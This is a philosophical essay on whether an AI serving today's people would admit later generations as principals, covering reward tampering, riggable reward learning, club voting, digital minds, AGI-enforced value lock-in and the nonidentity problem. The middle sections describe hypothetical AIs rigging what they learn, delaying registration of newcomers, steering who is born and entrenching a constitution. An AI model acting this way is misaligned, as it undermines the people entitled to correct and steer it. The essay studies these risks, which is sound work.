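People alive today might want to stop admitting new generations out of concern for others rather than greed. They may fear that later people will glorify war or think it their duty to enslave their enemies, and want to protect the victims. If values drift far enough, admitting each new generation would give some control over a powerful AI to people whose aims today's principals would find appalling.

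Before AI, people with this fear could try to pass on their values through teaching and example, or hope that those who shared their values would live longer. An AI that kept the wishes of people alive in 2030 fixed would be much more reliable. It would also remove the need to persuade anyone, which is a reason to worry about it.

Yet values can drift away from those of the current generation and still improve by an impartial standard. An AI that had stopped admitting new people in 1800 would now be enforcing what the people of 1800 thought about marriage, religion and the education of girls. Few people alive today would want that, and it would be odd for them to assume that stopping in 2030, unlike in any earlier year, would do no such damage.

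People who accept this still have reason to fear particular changes. They could protect a few things, such as a ban on slavery, from any later majority and leave the rest to newcomers. But the people who choose what to protect then have a power that newcomers lack, and they will protect more things the more they distrust their successors.

### Agents that plan around changes to their goals

Computer scientists have studied a more general version of step 4, usually without newcomers in mind: whether an agent that can rewrite its own goals would do so. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an AI whose designer wants it to play chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the AI type a command that makes its utility function return the maximum score whatever happens. An agent that judges the future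 by the utility function it will have then would type the command. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees what the modification will do and judges the result by its current utility function. Such an agent sees that typing the command would make it stop trying to win at chess. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar result, that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function.

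Wei Dai's AI rewrites its goal, unlike the agents in these results, because *U′* has a date built into it. A chess-playing goal stays the same if the agent leaves its code alone. *U′* changes what the AI pursues whenever someone is born, even if nobody touches the code, so an AI that wants to go on pursuing what it pursues today has to edit its code. Everitt, Filan and their co-authors consider this preference safe for designers, but here it leads the AI to shut newcomers out.

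Other designs behave differently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) considers agents that learn by trying to earn a high score under a rule that can change while they work. In one example, an agent moves around a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds brought to a goal area, but the scoring rule initially rewards rocks. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects the rule. Other squares let the agent change the rule.

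| How the agent plans | What it does in the grid | What a similar AI might do about newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| It maximises whatever score it will receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both | Look for principals who are easy to please |
| It judges by its present rule and plans for changes to that rule | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Keep newcomers out |
| It judges by its present rule and ignores the possibility of change | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds | Let newcomers in |
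| It treats the user's corrections as evidence about a goal that never changes | Visits the user as soon as possible | Consult newcomers if it considers their wishes good evidence |

The third agent is the most promising for rolling inclusion. It chooses each action as if its present rule would govern all its later actions. That assumption is false, but because of it the agent sees no benefit in stopping anyone from changing the rule. An AI built this way could serve the people of 2030 faithfully without trying to stop the people of 2060 from being added to those it serves.

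Everitt and colleagues prove this only under certain assumptions, including that the scoring rule is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. An AI's list of principals is unlikely to be private in this sense. If families or governments know that every new person adds to their weight, some may have more children for that reason, and the list will then affect the world directly. An AI that notices this could gain a motive to interfere with the list.

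Ignoring change also wastes effort. In the grid, the agent may push rocks to the goal area and later have to clear them away to make room for diamonds. Similarly, an AI that doesn't plan for new principals might spend twenty years building half of a canal that they will abandon.

An agent that ignores changes to its goal has another drawback, which bears directly on premise 1. It won't resist those changes, but it won't protect the goal from them either. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to guard the rule against accidents or to let the user change it. If present people told the third kind of AI to stop admitting newcomers, it would have no incentive to preserve the old rule. The design removes the AI's own reason to stop admitting newcomers but doesn't change present people's reasons. Engineers may also build one kind of agent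 without choosing to. Earlier analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA, a common learning algorithm, naturally plan for such changes, while Q-learning, another common algorithm, naturally ignores them.

### Learning that an AI cannot rig

The fourth agent in the table tries to discover a goal that it cannot alter. If an AI could learn newcomers' wishes this way, it might welcome new principals as sources of information. But an AI that plans housing, work and medicine influences who becomes a principal, and therefore what it will learn.

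*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties of a learning process that would prevent an agent from steering what it learns. A learning process here assigns probabilities to possible goals from everything the agent has done and observed.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions do not change the goal it can expect to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. It is *uninfluenceable* if the agent only learns facts about its environment that already determine the goal. In symbols, uninfluenceability requires that the probability of goal *R* after history *h* equal the sum, over all possible environments *μ*, of *P*(*R* | *μ*) × *P*(*μ* | *h*). The agent's actions can affect how much it knows about *μ*, but not which goal belongs to which *μ*.

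In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent recommends. The child asks one parent and accepts the answer as final. Reward is easier to earn from banking, which is worth 10, than from medicine, which is worth 1.

- If both parents are certain to agree, and the child doesn't know what they will recommend, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
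- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. The child has an even chance of either career whichever parent it asks, but when the parents disagree, its choice of parent decides the outcome.
- If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask.

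Unriggability alone offers limited protection. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play white or black in a chess game, depending on a coin toss, and be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded when its side loses. The agent is still equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

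They also tested simulated agents on a small grid where money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracted 0.1. In one version, both parents would have recommended medicine. The agent could predict this, but it remained officially undecided until it asked one of them. It went for the money without asking. It earned 4.9 by its own calculation, but −0.1 when judged as a doctor. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

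An AI could avoid newcomers in much the same way. Suppose people become principals only when an official registers them, and the AI predicts that the next cohort's wishes will be hard to satisfy. If it will be judged by the wishes of whoever is registered, it has a reason to delay registration, even though it already knows what the newcomers want. Admitting people automatically at birth would prevent this, but the AI could still influence which people are born, for example by favouring a housing plan that attracts families likely to raise undemanding children.

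Armstrong and colleagues propose a general remedy, which they illustrate with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If the reward is instead whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself and so choose its own goal. But if the reward is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, writing a message would not change the goal.

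For admission, the first envelope corresponds to *U″*, with its list fixed in the past. The second corresponds to serving whoever exists in 2060. The third would have the AI serve the people who would have existed in 2060 if nobody had switched it on. But after thirty years in which the AI has influenced where people live and when they have children, hardly any of the children born will be ones who would have existed without it. The AI would therefore serve people who were never born and give no weight to most of the young people around it. Engineers could use the imaginary population only as a guide to what newcomers would have wanted without the AI's influence, but the actual newcomers still couldn't overrule that guide.

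Stuart Armstrong, that paper's first author, had suggested a simpler remedy ten years earlier in the comments on Wei Dai's post. The AI would judge its actions by people's current wishes, ignore any effect on those wishes, and treat deaths as very bad. JustinShovelain asked what would stop such an AI from immediately deciding to care only about today's wishes forever. Another commenter, arbimote, noted that if the AI froze someone to save their life, the frozen person might have no current wishes, so the AI could disregard them. Armstrong conceded that the idea did not work, at least in its simple form.

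The later paper contains a more serious warning for rolling inclusion. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers who want an unriggable process must settle a great deal rigorously in advance. Rolling inclusion depends on later people modifying the AI's goals while it runs. Its designers can protect those people from manipulation by settling more at the start, but that leaves newcomers less to decide.

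An AI that learns about a fixed goal has one advantage. When it is unsure what it will learn, it may plan for several possible goals at once, which according to Everitt and colleagues could make it more careful about side effects. For example, an AI that doesn't know whether newcomers will want forests or farmland has a reason to avoid clearing every forest. But it would treat newcomers' corrections only as evidence about the goal, so it can ignore a correction it judges uninformative. If it has misjudged the evidence, it will ignore people who are right.

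### Clubs that turn away people they like

People face a similar problem whenever a group's members decide who may join and the new members will vote on later applications. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara run a gardening club by majority vote. Ann and Ben think five members would be ideal, would accept three and would hate nine. Cara would like nine, and would prefer five to three. Dan and Eve want to join, and both agree with Cara.

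Everyone prefers a club of five to a club of three. But if Dan and Eve join, they and Cara will have three of the five votes and will admit four more people. Ann and Ben foresee this, so they use their two votes out of three to reject Dan and Eve, and the club stays at three.

Kevin Roberts analysed clubs of this kind in *Dynamic Voting in Clubs*, and Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin developed a more general theory in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In one of their political examples, an elite would like to share some power with the middle class but refuses, because the middle class would then introduce full democracy. So people may resist a change they would welcome if they were sure no further change would follow.

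Dan and Eve could promise to stop at five, but once they were members they would have no reason to keep the promise. Ann and Ben would accept them if the club first gave the founders a permanent veto over further growth. An AI's present principals could make a similar compromise by admitting newcomers with less than equal weight. Newcomers would then have some weight, but premise 1 would be false because it requires equal weight.

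The model fits some kinds of admission better than others. In a democracy, each year's 18-year-olds gain the vote automatically, and older voters would have to pass a law to stop them. Jefferson saw how much depends on who has to act, and he preferred laws that expire to laws that people must repeal. Rolling inclusion would be safer if admission were automatic and excluding someone required a large majority. Parents' affection also helps, because older voters are admitting their own children. Neither protection is certain to survive when the newcomers are strangers, or when one instruction to an AI can change the rule for everyone.

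### Principals who can be copied

Some newcomers might be digital minds, meaning conscious programs with interests. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) discusses what rapid copying of such minds would mean for equal political rights.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 principals, and one is a digital mind that copies itself once a day, as does each of its copies. After ten days there are 1,024 of them and 999 other principals, so the copies hold a majority. Human newcomers would need about 40 years to match the weight of their elders. In that time older and younger people can influence one another, and people can't have children fast enough to swing an upcoming vote.

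Present people therefore have a stronger reason to refuse a digital mind than to refuse a human baby, even if they consider the two equally deserving. They also face the gardening club's problem, since people who would happily share power with their children may hesitate if they expect those children to admit minds that can multiply overnight.

A limit on copying would let each digital mind keep a full vote, but someone would have to enforce it, and the people who set it would control how many newcomers of this kind could arrive. The alternative, dividing the original's vote among its copies, would remove the advantage of copying before an election. But each of the 1,024 copies would have less than a thousandth of a vote, even after years of living apart and coming to disagree with one another.

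## Decisions already closed when later people arrive

Suppose the AI keeps admitting newcomers with equal weight. Premise 2 is that the decisions that matter to them will still be open when they arrive. That is true of only some decisions, and advanced AI could make it false of many more.

### What newcomers can still undo

Newcomers can repeal some decisions. Suppose in 2030 an AI that plans a town bans buildings of more than four floors because its principals like the view of the hills. By 2060 most residents would rather have more homes, so the AI lifts the ban. People who paid high rents for thirty years don't get that money back, but builders can now build as high as they could have without the ban.

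Newcomers can repair the effects of other decisions, but at a cost. Schmidt and Barrett write that most of the carbon dioxide people emit today will leave the atmosphere within 200 years, but 20–35% can stay for thousands of years longer. Newcomers will have to either pay to remove the gas or live with the heat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a harmful resource policy may leave later people with too few options unless they have, and can afford, technologies that let them adapt. Newcomers in a rich country may therefore be able to repair damage that newcomers in a poor one have to accept.

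Sometimes newcomers cannot undo an earlier decision. If the town's AI drains the only marsh where a species of orchid grows, and nobody has kept any seed, no vote or sum of money will bring the orchid back in 2060.

Laws are often harder to undo than they look. Schmidt and Barrett describe institutions as "sticky", because earlier decisions constrain later ones. Many former colonies have long had the legal power to replace the dysfunctional institutions that colonisers installed, but still struggle to do so. Similarly, if the town's AI has spent thirty years laying out pipes, schools and bus routes for low buildings, the town would have to pay to adapt them after lifting the ban.

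### How AI could make decisions permanent

Many rulers have tried to settle the future, and most have failed. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, gives three reasons in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Rulers die, cannot precisely determine the next generation's values, and cannot set up institutions that will reliably pursue their goals after their death. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, could remove all three limits.

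His main example follows *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Suppose one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could proceed like this:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, all police and military robots might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building robots that don't, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
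3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single fire or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the AGIs that do the enforcing learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they have kept their goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of letting the Supreme Court interpret it. Human enforcement tends to loosen over time as judges retire, police officers ignore violations, and each new group of officials reads the old text a little differently. Newcomers have often benefited from this before they had the votes to change a law. An AGI would not retire or get tired, and the reloaded original would reject the new readings.

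The plan does not require a single dominant power. A country could follow the same steps within its own borders, and two countries could have AGIs enforce a treaty between them, provided each could verify the goals of the other's AGIs.

Finnveden and his co-authors count a feature of society as locked in once its long-run outcome is much less uncertain. Their definition includes policies that powerful people could reverse but never will. Those cases are less hopeless for newcomers than the loss of the orchid, because newcomers with enough influence can change what the people in charge merely refuse to change, unless their elders exclude them or bring them up to agree.

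Newcomers gain weight partly because older people die. If people stopped dying today and births continued at the same rate, newcomers would need 80 years to match their elders' weight, instead of the 40 they need when everyone lives to 80. MacAskill thinks AGI could lead to very long lives, which would also give powerful people a selfish reason to keep their power, since they could enjoy it for much longer.

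Leaders could start with temporary control and extend it indefinitely. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for only ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then secures forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government takes power in 2030, the three periods end in 2040, 2060 and 2100. In 2030 its leaders could not have bound anyone beyond 2040, but by the time someone first votes in 2044, they will have had fourteen years to prepare.

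MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. He estimates, as a personal judgment, that the variance in the value of the future, roughly the spread between the good and bad futures that are still possible, will shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. If he is right, newcomers would still have a great deal to decide.

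### Dividing up space

The largest decisions that could close early may be about space. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that humanity produces about 0.01% as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight. The sun emits about a billion times as much energy as Earth receives. They also expect that once robots can build factories and more robots, industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. A country or company that started claiming resources in space slightly before its rivals might therefore outgrow them without fighting.

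Whether claims to star systems would last depends on how hard they are to take away. MacAskill considers a future in which a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, so its first owners can keep it indefinitely. Almost everything would then belong to the groups that are strongest when settlement begins, if the rule is "finders keepers", or to the richest bidders, if governments hold an auction. A more principled procedure could still be misguided, and its mistakes would last just as long. Someone born after the systems were allocated could get one only by inheriting it, receiving it as a gift or trading for it. Rolling inclusion would give that person an equal say over whatever the AI still controlled, but not over star systems that already had owners.

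Distance makes it hard to recall a spacecraft after launch. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy output could send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If a craft leaves at 99% of the speed of light and people on Earth send a radio message after it one year later, the message takes 99 years to reach it.

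But the spacecraft MacAskill describes would build radio telescopes when they arrived, to receive further instructions. If the senders left the purpose of each settlement open, people born during the journey could still choose whether to build cities, mine the planets or leave them alone, though not whether to go.

Some of these questions may arise much closer to Earth. In a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could use a lead in rocket launches to lock its rivals out of space. They consider the possibility that SpaceX's Starship rocket, once flying, will give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and how rivals might fight back.

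### Rivals, changing values and decaying software

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any power could keep control for so long. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that immortality is far from enough for either world domination or stable values. He notes that biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change, and software can last forever but "consistently rots". Hanson thinks one power could impose its values everywhere only if a single AI suddenly became far more powerful than everyone else, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even that power would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

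Competition between powers is a good reason to doubt that one order will rule the world forever, but it doesn't necessarily give newcomers a say in the rules they live under. Two rivals, each secure behind its own defences, can keep two constitutions fixed. If one conquers the other, it may abolish the loser's constitution without consulting newcomers about what should replace it. A rule also doesn't have to last forever to defeat premise 2, because one that collapses in 2300 is permanent for someone born in 2060.

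Changing values raise a similar difficulty. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) compares ways for a civilisation to outlast its star and warns that settlers in another system would be cut off from home. Messages would take years, the settlers would have no obligation to stay in touch, and the two societies might diverge in ideology and technology until they came into conflict. If so, the founders' plan would fail because they couldn't permanently set the settlements' values. But people born later on Earth still couldn't recover the resources committed to the settlements, so they wouldn't get another chance to decide.

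*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) takes the opposite view, claiming that the values people build into AI governance today will outlast the moral understanding behind them. The paper doesn't test this claim, and Hanson's examples of organisations that changed are a reason not to assume that these values will last automatically.

Engineers might also fail to build what the plan requires. They first have to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend. The treaty version also relies on future advances that would let people read an AGI's goals from its internal workings. Reloading the original protects against gradual changes, but a mistake in the original could still lock in something nobody wanted.

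A technical failure does not necessarily give newcomers control either. If the AI that runs a region's dams degrades until it no longer responds to instructions, people born later will have no more control over the water than if it had obeyed its founders perfectly.

### Eighteen years without a vote

The baby in the small flat is due in December 2026. The household AI will count the baby from birth, but the baby will not be able to vote in national elections until turning 18 in December 2044. A public AI could also count the baby from birth, but the adult speaking for the baby would belong to an earlier generation.

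The wait also means that newcomers gain power more slowly as a group. If everyone lives to 80 and the population stays constant, people born from December 2026 onwards will be half of the population in December 2066, but they won't be half of the voters until December 2075.

Repairs may become more expensive before later people get a say. Suppose a chemical leaks into a town's groundwater and spreads. Cleaning it up would cost 10 units in the first year, and the cost doubles every ten years. Clean water is worth 60 units to the residents, so cleanup is worthwhile for almost 26 years. For someone born ten years after the leak, the cost is 20 units at birth and about 70 by the time they can vote at 18. Cleanup stops being worthwhile when they are 15.

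AI could develop a great deal during the same years. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gives a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, when the baby will be 15 months old. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) does not expect AGI until 2050, when the baby will be 23 and will have been able to vote for about five years.

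That forecast assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by then that AGI exists. The forecast's definition of AGI also requires the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could do research, and even help enforce a constitution, without meeting that standard.

The two dates refer to different events, and one is a company's target rather than a forecast. Either kind of AI would close decisions only if someone used it to do so. But MacAskill expects AGI to lead society to develop many major technologies within years or decades. If OpenAI meets its target and AGI follows quickly, other people may settle much of the baby's future before the baby can read, but if the median expert is right, the baby will have grown up in time to vote on some of the rules.

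In 2025, MacAskill cited a forecast from the site Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045, almost exactly when the baby will be old enough to vote. If AGI arrives later, more of today's children can take part, but even if it takes until 2050, people born after 2032 will still be under 18.

### Harms that come after the overlap

Philosophers have discussed an older version of this problem that does not involve AI. Generations that overlap can cooperate out of self-interest. For example, working adults pay for old people's pensions and expect the next generation to pay for theirs. If old people have treated the workers badly, the workers can pay them less. The philosopher Joseph Heath defends this kind of cooperation as a basis for justice between generations, including those that never meet, because each generation deals with the next.

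Stephen Gardiner, who described the "tyranny of the contemporary", calls the simplest form of this difficulty the "pure intergenerational problem". He imagines generations that do not overlap, each of which can take benefits and leave the burdens to its successors. The successors cannot bargain with the dead or punish them. Real generations do overlap, but some harms come so late that the overlap doesn't help the victims.

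The store of toxic waste will leak about 150 years from now, in 2176. If the baby's parents are both 30 now and everyone lives to 80, the parents will die around 2076. The people the leak harms will be born in 2096 or later, so none of them will meet the parents. The baby will live until 2106 and will meet the oldest victims only when they are ten or younger, too young to vote in the same elections.

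A defender of overlapping cooperation can reply that the chain still reaches the victims, because each generation can make demands of the one before it while both are alive. The baby's own children will grow old among the victims, who could refuse to support them if they had left the store unrepaired. The baby's children would therefore have a reason to demand repairs from the baby's generation, which would have a reason to demand them from the baby's parents.

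This could work if every generation knew about the store and expected the next one to punish neglect. But if each generation expects the next to do nothing, it gains nothing by repairing the store or punishing its elders, so self-interest supports neglect as easily as cooperation. And if the store becomes impossible to repair after 2076, threatening the baby's children won't help the victims, because those children will have no way to do what the victims want.

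An AI that served every generation could help by keeping an accurate record of the store and reminding people about it. It could also give young people equal weight before they gained bargaining power. But in 2076, none of its principals would live long enough to suffer from the leak, so what it did for the victims would depend on how much the people alive then cared about them.

### Expiry dates

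In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them after, say, 20 years, which is close to Jefferson's 19. With fixed 20-year terms, everyone who lives to 38 could vote at least once on renewing each law in force when they turned 18.

Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, shows how temporary rules can work. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The permanent agreements came into force four years later. MacAskill thinks that making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. However, Intelsat's members were renegotiating with their contemporaries, so they did not have to wait for a new generation to grow up.

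MacAskill also suggests measuring a law's term by how much computation has taken place, so that the law would lapse sooner if AI sped everything up. That would protect people from being stuck with rules written for a world that had since changed. It could work badly for children, though, because they would not grow up any faster. If AIs used up 20 years' worth of computation in three years, a 20-year law passed on the day a child was born would come up for renewal before the child started school.

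Expiry dates work best for decisions that people could repeal anyway. An expiry date can't restore the orchid or recall a spacecraft. Leaders trying to reach lock-in escape velocity might even welcome a ten-year limit if they expected to control the vote on renewal.

### Shares reserved for newcomers

When people divide something that would be hard to divide again, they could set some of it aside for later generations. Suppose the people alive now agree to take half of 100 valuable asteroids and reserve the rest for those born later. If each later generation also takes half of what remains, the second gets 25, the third about 12, and the seventh less than one. An equal split would require knowing how many generations there will be and how many people each will contain, which depends partly on what earlier generations do with their asteroids.

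Leases would avoid this calculation. Nobody would own an asteroid permanently, and everyone alive in a given year would receive an equal share of the rent. Leasing suits solar farms, which keep producing, better than mines, where one generation can remove all the metal and leave none for the next. Leases also work only if they can be ended, and if a tenant can defend an asteroid against everyone else, its legal owners may never get it back.

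Someone would also have to look after the reserve until newcomers could claim it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions proposals for trustees and public offices that would stop present decisions from unduly determining later people's choices. Trustees could, for example, refuse to sell the asteroids in an election year. But people alive now would appoint the trustees and decide how much to reserve, so the reserve would be a grant, like the 20 units for new towns, even if newcomers could later spend it as they wished.

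### Postponing what cannot be undone

If an irreversible decision can wait, the simplest protection may be to postpone it. MacAskill suggests delaying large-scale settlement of space through treaties or temporary norms, some of which might take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of Earth's. New laws could also require international agreement before anyone travelled beyond the solar system or claimed resources there. He would also like to slow the development of advanced AI, which would delay many other irreversible decisions at once.

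The obvious danger is that one country waits and another does not. MacAskill accepts that the United States and China would each be tempted to break an agreement and race ahead. But he doubts that the leaders of either country want an economy that doubles every six months, and he expects each to find out fairly quickly if the other cheats. Each could then respond by breaking the agreement too, and that threat makes it easier to keep cooperating. This argument is more convincing for power stations and chip factories, which are hard to hide, than for improvements in software, where MacAskill expects enforcement to be difficult.

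Another objection, from Hanson, is that a central power strong enough to make everyone wait would also be strong enough to make its own values permanent, so enforcing a delay could cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. The book he was reviewing recognises a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in. Hanson's warning is strongest where a delay needs a single world authority. It applies less to an agreement between several powers that monitor one another, though such an agreement is also easier to break.

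Postponing a decision also affects who will exist. Suppose the mother in the small flat is 32, and the parents leave the decision about the house until the baby is old enough to vote. The mother will then be 50, and the third child will almost certainly never be born. Waiting gives the baby a say, but in practice it also means choosing to stay in the flat. If a country delays building new towns for twenty years, the people who then vote on the towns will be a partly different group from those who would have grown up in them.

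Some early commitments help later people. If the people AI is aligned with in 2030 guarantee everyone born later an equal vote and a free press, those later generations will be able to change almost everything else. The four steps that could preserve a dictatorship could also protect each new generation's right to vote. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have made some of their liberal values last for a very long time by writing them into the Constitution, especially if AGIs one day enforce institutions based on those values.

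But people can be wrong about which rights to protect. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that trying to lock in today's best guesses forever risks making errors permanent before anyone notices them. For instance, a rule that gives the vote to humans at 18 may look unjust if digital minds turn out to have interests. One compromise would be to let people amend a protected right only through two votes held twenty years apart. If a majority voted to abolish the right in 2030, people who were babies then could vote to keep it in 2050.

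## Whether people can object to the decision that brought them into existence

Suppose the family in the small flat moves to the house outside the city, and the third child is born there. The house is on a busy road, and the fumes give the two younger children asthma. When they grow up, both complain that the move was bad for them. The child who was due in December 2026 has a good case, because that child would otherwise have grown up in the flat with healthier lungs. But the third child would never have been born if the family had stayed, and life with asthma is well worth living, so it is hard to see how the move left that child worse off.

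This is the nonidentity problem, and it casts doubt on premise 3, that newcomers can object to whatever wronged them. It would arise even if the AI admitted everyone and every decision stayed open.

Being born after a decision does not by itself prevent someone from objecting to it. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, a part of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through unhurt, so he has harmed that child. Some philosophers argue that people who do not exist yet cannot have rights. Griffith, in *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time*, answers that a right and the matching duty can exist at different times. On that view, the child has a right not to be hurt when walking through the wood, and whoever has the glass a century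 earlier has a duty to bury it.

### How policies change who is born

The third child's case is different because it depends on how people come to exist. Parfit argues that any given person would never have existed if their parents had not conceived a child within a month of when they did, because that child would have come from a different egg and sperm. He quotes a woman who finds it fascinating to wonder who we would have been if our parents had married other people, and answers that we would have been no one.

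A month is a cautious limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out that a delay of less than a second would probably let a different sperm reach the egg. In 1982, Gregory Kavka called this the "precariousness" of existence. Thomas Schwartz had written about the nonidentity problem in 1978 and Robert Adams in 1979. Griffith credits Parfit with stating it most forcefully.

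A policy can change who is born even if it isn't designed to and has nothing to do with housing or families. The European Union's Erasmus programme, which pays for students to study abroad, has had more than 15 million participants since 1987. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intergenerational justice, the European Commission found that more than a million babies may have been born as a result. An AI that plans a country's homes, jobs and transport would influence where nearly everyone lives, whom they meet and what time they get home from work, and therefore who is born.

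The share of people who would have existed whichever way a decision went shrinks with each generation. Suppose an AI chooses between two national plans, and of the children whose parents would exist and have children under either plan, four fifths would be born whichever one it chose. Suppose also that people choose partners without regard to whether those partners would have existed under the other plan. In the first generation, 80% of people would have existed either way. In the second, 64% of people have two parents who would have existed either way, and four fifths of those people, or 51% of the generation, would have existed either way themselves. The share falls to 21% in the third generation, 4% in the fourth and 0.1% in the fifth, about 150 years after the decision. Parfit also expected that after one or two centuries, nobody in the community would have been born whichever policy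 was chosen. He asks how many of us could truly claim we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

For digital minds, design and training would take the place of conception. If a company postponed a project for two years and then used a different design, it would plausibly build a different mind. The case is less clear if the company changes only some of the training data. The result might be a different mind or the same mind with a different upbringing, because there is no egg or sperm to help determine which.

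### Depletion

Parfit's main example is a community that must choose whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. If it chooses Depletion, the quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries than under Conservation, and then much lower for many centuries, because people will have to find alternatives to what their ancestors used up. The argument that this does no harm goes as follows:

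- The people who live in the later centuries would never have existed under Conservation.
- Their lives are worth living, so existing is not worse for them than never existing.
- Depletion is therefore worse for nobody who ever lives.
- A choice can be bad only if it is bad for someone.
- So there is nothing bad about choosing Depletion.

Parfit finds the conclusion very implausible. He thinks such a large fall in the quality of life must give people some moral reason not to choose Depletion, so he rejects the claim that whatever is bad must be bad for someone.

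A few philosophers accept the conclusion instead. David Boonin argues that Depletion seems wrong only because a low quality of life normally shows that somebody has made people worse off, and we find it hard to remember that this case is an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers who have clearly distinguished the two since Parfit still think Depletion is wrong. That reply seems right, although it doesn't explain what makes Depletion wrong.

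Parfit and Boonin both accept that the later people cannot say Depletion left them worse off than they would otherwise have been, which is already a serious difficulty for premise 3. David Velleman's *Persons in Prospect* describes the problem from the point of view of people in the twenty-second century, who walk to work and read by candlelight because we wasted resources. They will have to admit that we could not have saved those resources for them.

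### Everyone approves of either policy

Suppose that in 2030 a public AI is planning a new town. It can build quickly beside a motorway (policy A) or take two years longer and build beside a park (policy B). In the town's first years, 1,000 children will be born under either policy, but they will be different children, because couples will move in and conceive at different times. The children will have a well-being level of 50 under A and 80 under B, where any level above zero means a life worth living.

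In 2060 the AI asks everyone born in those years whether its decision was good for them. Whether it chose A or B, all 1,000 can answer that without that choice they would have had no life at all. A still worse policy that gave people lives at 5 would also have won by 1,000 votes to none.

| Who would exist | Verdict if the AI chose A | Verdict if the AI chose B |
|---|---|---|
| The same 1,000 people on both policies | 1,000 object | 1,000 approve |
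| A different 1,000 people on each policy | 1,000 approve | 1,000 approve |
| 100 people on both, 900 different people on each | 900 approve, 100 object | 1,000 approve |

In the top row, the vote works as premise 3 requires, because each person can compare two lives of their own. In the middle row, the vote gives no information about which policy was better, so someone who thought beforehand that there was an even chance the AI had chosen the better policy should still think so afterwards. An AI that aimed for newcomers' later approval could get it with any policy that gave them lives worth living.

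The bottom row is closer to what would happen in the first generation after a decision. A hundred people can complain that A left each of them 30 units worse off, but the other 900 can outvote them. This result depends on whether bringing someone into existence can benefit that person, and Parfit thinks people can reasonably hold either view. If it can, the 900 have gained a great deal from A. If it cannot, A was neither better nor worse for them, so they have no self-interested reason to vote, and the 100 objectors win. In the middle row, however, there would be no objections even if existence is not a benefit, because all 1,000 people would abstain.

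People who would have existed anyway can therefore sometimes object on behalf of everyone else. David Heyd accepts that the people a choice creates cannot object to it, but notes that the same choice may still harm other people. For example, the child due in December 2026 can object to the road on behalf of both children with asthma. But such people become rare after a few generations, as the shares above show. If a decision does its damage two centuries later, as Depletion does, nobody may be left who can object this way.

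### An electorate cannot choose itself

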